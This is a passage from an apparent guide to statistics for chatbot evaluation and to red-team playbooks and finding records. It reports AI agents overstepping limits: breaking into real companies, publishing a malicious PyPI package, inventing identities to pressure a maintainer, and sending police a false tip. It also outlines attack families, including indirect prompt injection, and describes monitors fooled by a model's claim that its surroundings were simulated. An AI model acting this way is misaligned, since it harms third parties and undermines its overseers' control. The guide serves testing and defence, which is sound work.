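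A difference in the number of responses allowed per prompt may have decided one comparison between two attacks. In its inventors' tests, an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a rival attack, GCG. For each harmful prompt, Generation Exploitation produced eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one for grading. GCG produced only one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

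Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Researchers who present a new attack should first show that it works better than sending the same prompt 50 times.

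The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from a nosy customer who tries once and gives up. The rate per goal matters more for fraud, because a criminal with a script will try many times. ASR-01 includes both rates and fixes the number of attempts, because the rate per goal is meaningless without that number.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Another language model often grades whether each attempt succeeded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites scale and consistency as the appeal of automated grading. But a consistent grader can also repeat the same error across many attempts.

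Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attempts that it correctly marks as failures. A team estimates them by having people label a sample of conversations and comparing the labels with the grader's. If p is the true success rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

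and rearranging gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test.

With the table's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, an observed attack success rate of 8% corrects to 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Real leaks account for 3.2 of the 8 percentage points and false alarms for the other 4.8. When the measured event is rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In the earlier example, 5.0% of valid attempts counted as successes, which is the rate this grader would produce for a chatbot that never leaks anything.

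False alarms distort the rate per goal even more. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, 20 attempts at one goal will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A perfectly secure chatbot would appear to fail on about 32 of the 50 goals.

The correction is also uncertain, because the team only estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this. For an observed 8% of 1,000 independent attempts and the labelled samples in the table, the interval runs from zero to about 7%. Grading another 10,000 attempts would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 harmless replies used to estimate specificity. The paper also shows how to divide up the labelling, and with these figures the supplier should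 label about eight harmless replies for every leak.

If people have to label conversations anyway, the supplier benefits from an automated grader only if the grader is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to correct a grader with using them to estimate the success rate directly. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the grader to help, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are successes. By the same formula, they must reach about 97% if the true success rate is 3.5%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

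When failures are rare, people's time is better spent reading every conversation the grader flags. In the 8% example, that means an afternoon reading 80 conversations, of which about 32 would turn out to be real leaks. This removes the false alarms, so the estimate only needs correcting for missed leaks. Dividing 3.2% by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 3.5% again, but the interval is now roughly 2% to 5%, a bigger improvement than thousands of extra attempts would bring.

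### How accurate language-model graders are

Recent studies disagree widely about the accuracy of LLM graders, mostly because they test them on different tasks. Short factual answers are the easiest to grade. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded against reference answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.93 between the model and each person, and about the same between the two people. Agreement was highest in mathematics.

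People disagree more about how to grade longer answers, which limits how well any grader can do. For the reasoning benchmark *Watson & Holmes* (2026), five people independently marked sample answers. They gave the same grade 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 87.4% of the time. The experimenters chose the best of several grading prompts using the same answers, which slightly inflates GPT-4.1's figure, but even the worst prompt reached 85.2%.

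Results for attacks are much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. An automated grader had flagged them all as harmful, but human labels confirmed only 1,437 (22%). The paper also tests four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. An attack that generates many responses and chooses among them looked strongest in one comparison but was the weakest after correction, because it had benefited from the grader's false alarms, as the arithmetic above would predict.

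These figures probably understate how well graders do in ordinary use. The human labellers saw only outputs that one grader had flagged, so the figures leave out the thousands of plain refusals that any grader would get right. The graders are also older, specialised models, and a leading model of late 2026 might well do better. But on some kinds of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of three models cannot replace human review.

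The supplier shouldn't copy any of these figures into ASR-01, because a grader's accuracy depends on what it grades. Finding another customer's address in a reply is far easier than deciding whether an essay is propaganda.

A grader's mistakes also depend on which system produced the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each of which attackers defeat half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The grader mostly misses successful attacks on the first system and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second. The measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second system looks much less safe.

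Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction formula can make this worse. Its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect grader. In tests with two graders and two small models on mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the denominator ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. For the grader Mistral Large, the denominator was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used one model's answers to correct the scores of both, the worse model was ranked higher with high confidence in one comparison.

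So the supplier should measure its grader again whenever it changes the chatbot's underlying model, and give separate figures for each system it compares. The grader can change too. Users of the Palo Alto Networks tool can correct a wrong verdict, and the tool uses these corrections to guide its grader in later scans of the same system. The exported record is useful to an auditor because it keeps the original verdict, the correction, the user's identity and the time. But if the success rate falls between March and June, the cause may be an improvement in either the chatbot or the grader.

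### Confidence bounds and repeated attempts

Suppose people have checked everything and found no leaks. The usual margin of error, about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, is then zero, which is badly wrong after 30 attempts and still wrong after 3,000.

The exact binomial bound avoids this. If the true leak rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n. The test plan uses 300 attempts because that gives a bound of about 1%.

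When there are a few failures, the same reasoning applies, and the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. One leak in 300 attempts gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, and two give about 2.1%. The catalogue should label this bound as one-sided, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side and so has a higher upper end, about 3.7/n after no failures.

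These bounds, like the sample sizes in the test plan, assume independent attempts, and 20 attempts at one goal are usually alike. Statisticians describe the similarity within a group by the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 when attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals, and 1 when they all succeed or fail together. With n attempts in groups of m, the effective sample size is

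n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 1,000 attempts with m = 20 and r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149. If none of the attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.0%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent attempts. A supplier with a limit of 1% would therefore fail, but would pass if the attempts were wrongly treated as independent.

Counting the goals with at least one success can reveal clustering. Forty-five successes scattered at random would fall on about 30 of the 50 goals. They fell on 20, so the attempts were not independent. When no attempt succeeds, the data contain no information about r, so the team can borrow a value from earlier tests or, to be safe, count each goal once. Counted once each, 50 goals without a leak give an upper bound of about 6%. The supplier could learn much more from the same 1,000 attempts by testing 500 goals twice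 each instead of 50 goals 20 times each.

When there are some successes, resampling accounts for the clustering without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, combines resampling with the correction for grader error. The researchers used an automated judge, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, to estimate how often different reviewers' comments were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random from their set of 82, allowing repeats, and kept all the comments on each paper together. They also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small samples used to estimate them, then calculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. The supplier can do the same, resampling goals instead of papers.

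### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

It can be similarly unclear what a measurement of factual errors covers. If the chatbot gets 95% of the 400 billing questions right, that figure could describe only those 400 questions or estimate its accuracy on everything customers might ask.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of the kind that the set represents. The best estimates of the two are often about the same, but their uncertainty differs. A chatbot that always gives the same answers and gets 380 of 400 right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 95%, with no margin of error. Its generalised accuracy is 95% give or take about two points, because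 a different 400 questions could have given a different score.

Repeating the same questions can reduce the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy to any desired level, but it reduces the uncertainty about generalised accuracy only up to a point, after which the supplier needs new questions. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a lead that a customer would not see in use. FACT-01 resamples questions because the supplier cares about accuracy on customers' questions.

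Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models. These treat each answer as the result of a language model's ability and a question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as a sample from a wider population. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defence testers use the simplest kind to allow for good and bad days in field trials. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

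The method can also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other had logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. According to NIST, the models did well on some table questions and badly on others, but their results on any one question were fairly steady. On the logic questions, they were less consistent when given the same question again. A single score of 83% doesn't show this difference, though a developer would deal with the two kinds of variation quite differently.

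Mixed models need more assumptions than averages, and they can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If call-centre staff wrote mostly hard questions, the model will precisely estimate performance on hard questions. For one chatbot and 400 questions, resampling is probably enough. A supplier with results from a dozen versions would gain more from a mixed model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* covers a related technique, generalisability theory, which uses the size of each source of variation to work out how many questions and human raters a test needs.

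### Measuring the reliability of agents

If the supplier lets its chatbot set up payment plans, the chatbot becomes an agent, and average accuracy is even less informative. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time.

The Princeton University researchers who asked NIST to require repeated runs also propose twelve metrics for agents, in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes the same steps and uses similar amounts of resources when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well the agent copes with rephrased instructions, rearranged data and failing tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks its rules and how much harm follows.

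A catalogue needs separate entries for these measurements because an agent can score well on one and poorly on another. An agent might always set up the payment plan but only sometimes check the customer's identity first. It would score perfectly for consistent outcomes and poorly for consistent steps. In the Princeton tests, agents often coped with real faults such as timeouts but failed when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. For a billing chatbot, coping with rewording matters more, because customers phrase the same request in many ways.

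Wrong answer keys distort some of these metrics more than they distort accuracy. If an agent is confident and correct but the key is wrong, it loses a point for accuracy and also looks overconfident. The researchers found such mistakes in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When they kept only the tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

The safety metrics depend on full transcripts. The researchers had a language model check each transcript against a list of rules and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in τ-bench for every model they tested. This was not visible in the final scores. The checker is also a grader, so its entry should give its measured error, as any other grader's should.

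Managers will ask for a single score. Averaging consistency, robustness, predictability and safety would let a chatbot's excellent results on paraphrasing offset its wrongful disconnections. If the supplier must combine the metrics, it should at least show how, as NIST (2025) does with the measurement trees in its ARIA pilot.

### When a metric becomes a target

If the supplier starts paying its developers a bonus based on the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, they can raise this share by solving more customers' problems or by making the transfer button hard to find, which is quicker. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

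Automated graders make a metric easier to game, because developers can optimise against them thousands of times. In 2025, Zheng and others showed that a system that returned the same fixed text to every question could win 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better answer. A team can also game a grader to a lesser degree without meaning to. If it keeps whichever system prompt scores best, it will gradually exploit the grader's weaknesses as well as make some real improvements.

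Test questions also leak into training data, which is why NIST's AITE programme hides its datasets. The supplier can replace a quarter of its 400 questions every few months and compare scores on the old and new ones. If the chatbot gets 97% of the old questions right but only 90% of the new ones, the developers have probably been fitting it to the test.

Tracking a measure that nobody's bonus depends on also helps reveal gaming. If the share of conversations without a transfer rises and so does the number of customers who phone within a week, the chatbot is ending conversations without helping people. The entry for the transfer metric should name this check in its field on gaming.

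Revising a metric can change the reported rate even if the chatbot has not changed. Version 1.1 of ASR-01, for example, might count any account detail as a leak, where version 1.0 counted only full addresses, and the rate would jump. Keeping both definitions on record explains the jump, but to measure it the owner should have the team regrade some stored conversations from earlier tests and publish the results under both versions for the period where they overlap. The team can do this only if it kept the conversations as well as the scores. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

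The owner should retire a metric when adjusting its formula can't fix it. For example, every version of the chatbot may score between 99% and 100%, so that the test no longer separates good versions from bad. The questions may also have become public, or the grader's model may have gone out of service. The retired entry should stay in the catalogue, marked with the date, the reason and the identifier of its replacement. If the owner deleted FACT-01, nobody could interpret the error rate in last year's report.

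## What a red-team playbook contains and how a finding is recorded

The catalogue entry for attack success rate defines what counts as an attempt, and the playbook contains the instructions for making one. An organisation reuses these procedures across exercises, while the test plan states which of them apply to a particular system and why. If the electricity supplier later builds a second chatbot for its meter engineers, it will need a new test plan but can keep most of its playbook.

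The separation also helps auditors. A team that rewrites its procedures for each test can drop an awkward one without anyone noticing. If the plan reads "playbook version 3, all attack families except audio", an auditor can see the omission and ask about it.

### The parts of a playbook

The table shows how the supplier might divide the material between the two records.

| Part | Playbook (every exercise) | Plan (billing chatbot) |
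|---|---|---|
| Threat model | How to list attackers, their aims and what they can reach | Fraudsters, nosy neighbours, former partners looking for an address |
| Scope | Only systems the company has permission to attack | The chatbot, its filters and a copy of the account tool with invented customers |
| Team | Security skills plus knowledge of the users | Two outside testers, a call-centre supervisor, a Polish speaker |
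| Access | Levels from "chat window only" to "full view of the system" | Three days with the chat window, two with the system prompt |
| Attack families | A versioned list with a description of each | All except sound, which the chatbot can't process |
| Steps | Check normal operation, attack, log, repeat any success | 50 goals, 20 attempts at each, then free exploration |
| Time budget | Log hours for each attack family | 120 hours, a third of them for exploration |
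| Stopping rules | Who may end a run or the whole exercise, and when | Any contact with a live account ends the run |
| Legal limits | Material that nobody may create; permissions to obtain | Written permission from the model's developer and the reseller |
| Storage | A restricted store, with deletion dates | Transcripts for three years; harmful content for six months after the fix |
| Care of testers | Warnings, breaks, support and a right to decline | At most two hours a day on conversations with despairing customers |

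The threat model affects nearly everything else in the playbook. A former partner, for example, may already know a customer's date of birth and old address, so the team should test whether the chatbot reveals more to someone who knows these details. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends listing every way outside text can reach the system. For the supplier, that includes customers' messages, uploaded documents and whatever the account tool returns.

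Testers can easily leave their level of access out of a record, although it changes what a result means. Testers who can read the system prompt will usually find weaknesses faster than testers who see only the chat window, so a result of "no leaks in 120 hours" is stronger evidence if the testers had the prompt.

OWASP also recommends checking that each control works in normal use before anyone attacks it. Otherwise the team can't tell whether an attack defeated the control or the control never worked, for example because someone forgot to switch on a filter.

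The law limits what a red team can test. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, warns that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a criminal offence, so companies cannot directly test whether a model will produce it. In November 2025, the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers. A playbook should date its legal advice, because a team that relies on an old copy could break the law or skip a test it is now allowed to run.

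Ofcom also warns that red teaming can expose people to distressing content and harm their wellbeing. This can affect the evidence too, since a grader exhausted by hours of abusive transcripts will make more mistakes. The storage rules protect other people. If an attack reveals a real customer's address, pasting the transcript into the company's ordinary bug tracker would expose the address to everyone with access to the tracker.

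### Attack families

A playbook groups attacks by how they work, because individual prompts go out of date quickly. Each group's entry should name the route into the system, the weakness exploited and the evidence that the attack succeeded. Working prompts can stay in a separate library with restricted access.

In the simplest attacks, the tester tries to override the system's instructions with a direct request, perhaps by claiming authority or setting up a fictional scene. Other attacks use spelling changes, encodings or other languages to get past filters. In a gradual attack, the tester starts with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden one over many messages. OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a system that resists a single message may still give way in the tenth turn of a conversation.

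Indirect attacks hide instructions in material that the system reads, such as a document or web page. The supplier's testers should upload such a document through the real website, because pasting its text into the chat would skip the software that extracts and filters it.

Tool attacks try to make the system take an action, such as looking up the wrong account. OWASP recommends also sending forbidden requests directly to the tool, bypassing the language model. If the tool carries them out, the only protection is that the model follows its system prompt, and an attacker may be able to change that. Other attacks target the people who supervise the system. For example, testers might send a call-centre worker so many harmless approval requests that the worker stops reading them.

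Many tools automatically generate variations of an attack by swapping words or changing the format. They show how much effort an attacker needs, but OWASP gives this limited weight when estimating risk because attackers can use the same tools. A chatbot that leaks only after 200 rewordings is still vulnerable to organised criminals, even if casual attackers would give up first.

### What published guides ask teams to write down

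Most guides agree on the order of work and differ in how much evidence they want at the end. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four phases, which make a useful checklist for scope:

- model evaluation, which looks for weaknesses in the model itself, such as bias
- implementation evaluation, which covers the system prompt, guardrails and filters
- system evaluation, which covers the whole application, including storage and connections to other software
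- runtime evaluation, which covers how people and other agents might manipulate the system in use.

For the supplier, the last of the four phases would cover a fraudster who shows a call-centre worker a doctored chat transcript. A team that attacked only the rented model would have completed just one phase.

The guide, which describes itself as an introductory primer, calls for a record of every vulnerability, exploit scenario and weakness, with clear steps for fixing them, followed by a debriefing and retests. OWASP's *AI security testing* calls for more evidence in each finding, including steps for reproducing the failure and the rate at which it recurred. It also says the team should set minimum coverage in advance and report untested threats as separate findings. This last requirement is unusual, and it is very useful because a finding, unlike a sentence about limitations at the back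 of a report, has an owner and a deadline.

Ofcom describes four steps: set up the team and its objectives, attack, analyse the outputs, and act on the results. Its suggested practices include defining the harm clearly, setting metrics and keeping the option to end a roll-out if the vulnerabilities are excessive. Publication is optional. Ofcom wrote the paper to encourage discussion, not as formal guidance.

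The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, has fifteen steps, including confirming before the attacks begin how to escalate a problem and keeping records during them. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its findings using five elements: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, such as a customer of the supplier who might get another person's bill by mistyping an account number.

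A sensible playbook would combine all of these guides, because copying any one of them whole would leave gaps, particularly in the handling of the test environment. The supplier could take the phases from one OWASP document, the evidence rules from the other, the escalation step from Japan's guide and the description of findings from Microsoft's.

### Manual, automated and hybrid work

Programs can make far more attempts than people, and some evidence suggests that they also succeed more often. In 2025, Mulla and others analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform that challenges users to break AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though only about 5% of the users automated their attacks. Automation did best on challenges that rewarded systematic search. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded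 were about five times faster than automation.

The users chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may just have been better attackers. The challenges also had known solutions, but a red team attacking a billing chatbot doesn't know whether there is anything to find. That makes it much harder to decide when a program has searched enough.

Other evidence favours human testers. In 2024, Li and others had human testers attack defended language models over several turns. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of a set of harmful requests, while automated attacks on the same defences had reported success rates in the single digits. However, the automated attacks were single messages, so the result is at least as much evidence for the value of a long conversation as for the value of a human attacker, and programs can now hold long conversations too.

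People are harder to replace when the task is to decide what counts as harm. Microsoft's team gives the example of how a chatbot replies to a user in distress. In the supplier's case, someone from a debt charity will notice a cold or dangerous answer even if it contains no forbidden word.

In hybrid work, a person typically finds a weakness and a program repeats and varies the attack. This suits the supplier, because uploading the same document 40 times by hand is tedious. A program can also monitor the runs, but the playbook should have people read a sample of those it passes. When Anthropic tested its monitors on three real incidents, some that read the models' reasoning would have missed one incident because they accepted the model's explanation that its surroundings were simulated.

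### When a test reaches the real world

Those incidents happened in 2026, during tests of whether Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. Each occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had noticed it.

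In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it identified the company as real and stopped.

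Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified the three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic responded quickly once it began looking, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it reached hadn't detected the intrusions either.

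The search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those transcripts, dating from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no other case as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through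 Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

One environment was open by mistake and the other by choice, yet better procedures would have helped in both. Neither set of prompts told the models what was off limits. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route, which may have pushed agents towards other ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and a playbook can adopt most of them:

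1. Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution within its scope.
4. State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, as instructions.
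5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the exercise if it goes out of scope.

The wording in the fourth item matters because "You do not have internet access" becomes false if somebody has left a connection open, and may lead the model to treat real websites as simulated. "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction in that case. Instructions shouldn't be the only barrier, though. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

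AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. The same approach suits an electricity supplier. Its chatbot is unlikely to attack PyPI, but a test version connected to the live booking system could send an engineer to a real house for a meter reading invented for the test. The testers should use invented customers, a copy of the account tool and an email server that delivers nothing.

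### The false police tip

Models can also take unintended actions during ordinary web tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

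In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions will usually miss something, so a playbook should list what the system may do and have the network block everything else.

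The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Monitoring should have stopped the tip from reaching an investigator, but it was stopped only by luck, when it went to spam.

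A playbook needs separate deadlines for reviewing runs and for notifying anyone affected. The supplier might require someone to review, within 24 hours, every run that can reach outside systems, and to notify anyone affected within a day of confirming a problem. The playbook should list contacts in advance for the model's developer, the reseller, the data protection authority and the owners of connected systems. It should also let even the most junior tester end a run without permission, because an unnecessary stop loses only an afternoon of testing.

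Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a sensible stopping rule, but Anthropic adopted it after publishing two reports of its models breaking into real systems.

### One finding from discovery to closure

A finding starts as an odd reply in a transcript. Suppose that one of the supplier's outside testers uploads an old bill containing hidden instructions, and the chatbot uses its account tool to look up another (invented) customer and prints that customer's address. By the time the team closes it, the record might look like this:

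| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | RT-014, found on 3 February |
| Requirement | No account information for anyone not logged in to that account |
| System under test | Model version, system prompt 14, account tool 2.3, launch filters and settings |
| Evidence | Full transcript, uploaded file, tool calls and run record, in the restricted store |
| Reproduction | 6 leaks in 40 repeats, or 15% (95% interval: 6–30%) |
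| Severity | High; scores and reasons from two raters |
| Owner | Lead developer of the account tool |
| Decision | Fix before launch |
| Fix | The tool rejects every account number except the logged-in customer's |
| Retest | No leaks in 200 direct requests to the tool, 100 repeats of the attack or 100 variations |
| Regression test | RT-014-R, run after every change of model, prompt or tool |
| Residual risk | The chatbot still obeys some hidden instructions; see RT-019 |

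The tester should save the full transcript and configuration before trying anything else. A screenshot of the leaked address shows that something went wrong, but developers also need the tool call to see whether the chatbot looked up the wrong account or invented the address. These are different failures, and different people would be responsible for fixing them.

Full transcripts also let the team investigate causes. Anthropic used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing what it sees. Clues that an attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, which suggests that its mistake was partly about whether it had permission. The supplier could remove the hidden text and restart its chatbot from just before the leak to see whether the leaks stop, which would show that the text caused them.

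The team next records the reproduction rate, which is 6 leaks in 40 fresh sessions. It leaves out the original leak, since that leak was the reason for repeating the attack. A single transcript can also overstate good behaviour. The third of Anthropic's models stopped in one run after identifying its target as real, but it carried on attacking in most resampled runs.

The reproduction rate determines how many repeats the retest needs. If an attack works 15% of the time and developers change nothing, five repeats will still show no leak 44% of the time, and many teams would then close the finding. With 100 repeats, an unfixed attack would almost certainly succeed at least once, even if its true rate were at the bottom of the interval.

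Making the tool check the account number is a better fix than adding a line to the system prompt that tells the chatbot to ignore instructions in documents, and the team can test that check directly. The developers may think of the prompt change first. It might lower the rate, but protecting the data would still depend on the model. The retest should also include harmless uploads, to check that the chatbot still accepts them.

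In 4 of the 100 variations, the chatbot doesn't reveal anyone's details but tells the customer to call a phone number planted in the document. The original leak is fixed, but the chatbot still sometimes follows the hidden instructions. The team therefore opens a new finding, RT-019, and links it to RT-014. If the team closed RT-014 without doing this, the record would show a partial fix as a complete one.

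A regression test checks whether an old failure has come back. For RT-014, the direct requests to the tool take little enough compute to run after every change, and the 100 repeats might run before each release. The red team withholds some variations from the developers, as with the unused questions in the test plan.

Some risk remains even after good fixes. Suppose the supplier restricts the chatbot to a list of approved phone numbers but can't always stop it from obeying hidden instructions. The head of security might accept the remaining risk for three months, during the staged release, and require another review if the chatbot gains any new tool. The record needs to include that person's name, the reasons and the expiry date, because accepted risks without an expiry date tend to be forgotten.

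### Severity and disagreement between raters

The team uses severity scores to decide which failures to fix first and which can wait until after launch, so developers and testers often argue about them. The best-known scheme in computer security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Raters produce a score from 0 to 10 by answering questions such as how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and how badly it affects the confidentiality and integrity of data. CVSS suits the leaked address in RT-014 but is a poor fit for a cruel reply to a customer in debt, and it has no field for recording that an attack works 15% of the time.

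OWASP proposes four factors for agents: how much the system can do without approval, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. Under this scheme, an agent that cancels a customer's contract would score higher than one that wrongly describes the cancellation terms. For prompt injection, OWASP weighs the severity of harm against the likelihood of the attack, and advises testers to assume that attackers already know the technique. It also warns against dismissing a serious outcome because it seldom appeared in testing.

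Severity scores given to a decimal place are less consistent between raters than they look. In a 2023 study, Wunder and others surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some common types of vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave a different severity rating than before. These were conventional software flaws, which CVSS was designed to rate. Raters are unlikely to agree more about harmful language, though the study didn't test this.

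Assessments also change with the evidence. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after resampling and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behaviour reckless, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The record should keep both assessments and their dates, because overwriting the first would hide the change.

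Some disagreements come from rating different things. Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report, including the false tip, had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police pointed to the victims and grieving families behind unsolved cases. Both positions are reasonable if Anthropic was rating what happened and the police were describing what could have happened. AISI rated its 19 actions by potential harm, although it found no evidence of actual harm. A finding should therefore record actual and potential harm in separate fields.

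The supplier can have two people rate every finding independently, keep both scores, and have a third person settle large differences. It could also define each rating level with examples from its own business, because "High: reveals one customer's address to a stranger" leaves less room for argument than "High: significant impact".

### What red-team results can prove

A confirmed successful attack proves that the tested configuration can fail. One leaked address is enough to refute "the chatbot never reveals another customer's details", however many other attacks failed. Other configurations may not fail in the same way. Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with its public models, and the company found that one released model's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. A reader of RT-014 likewise needs to know that the launch filters were on.

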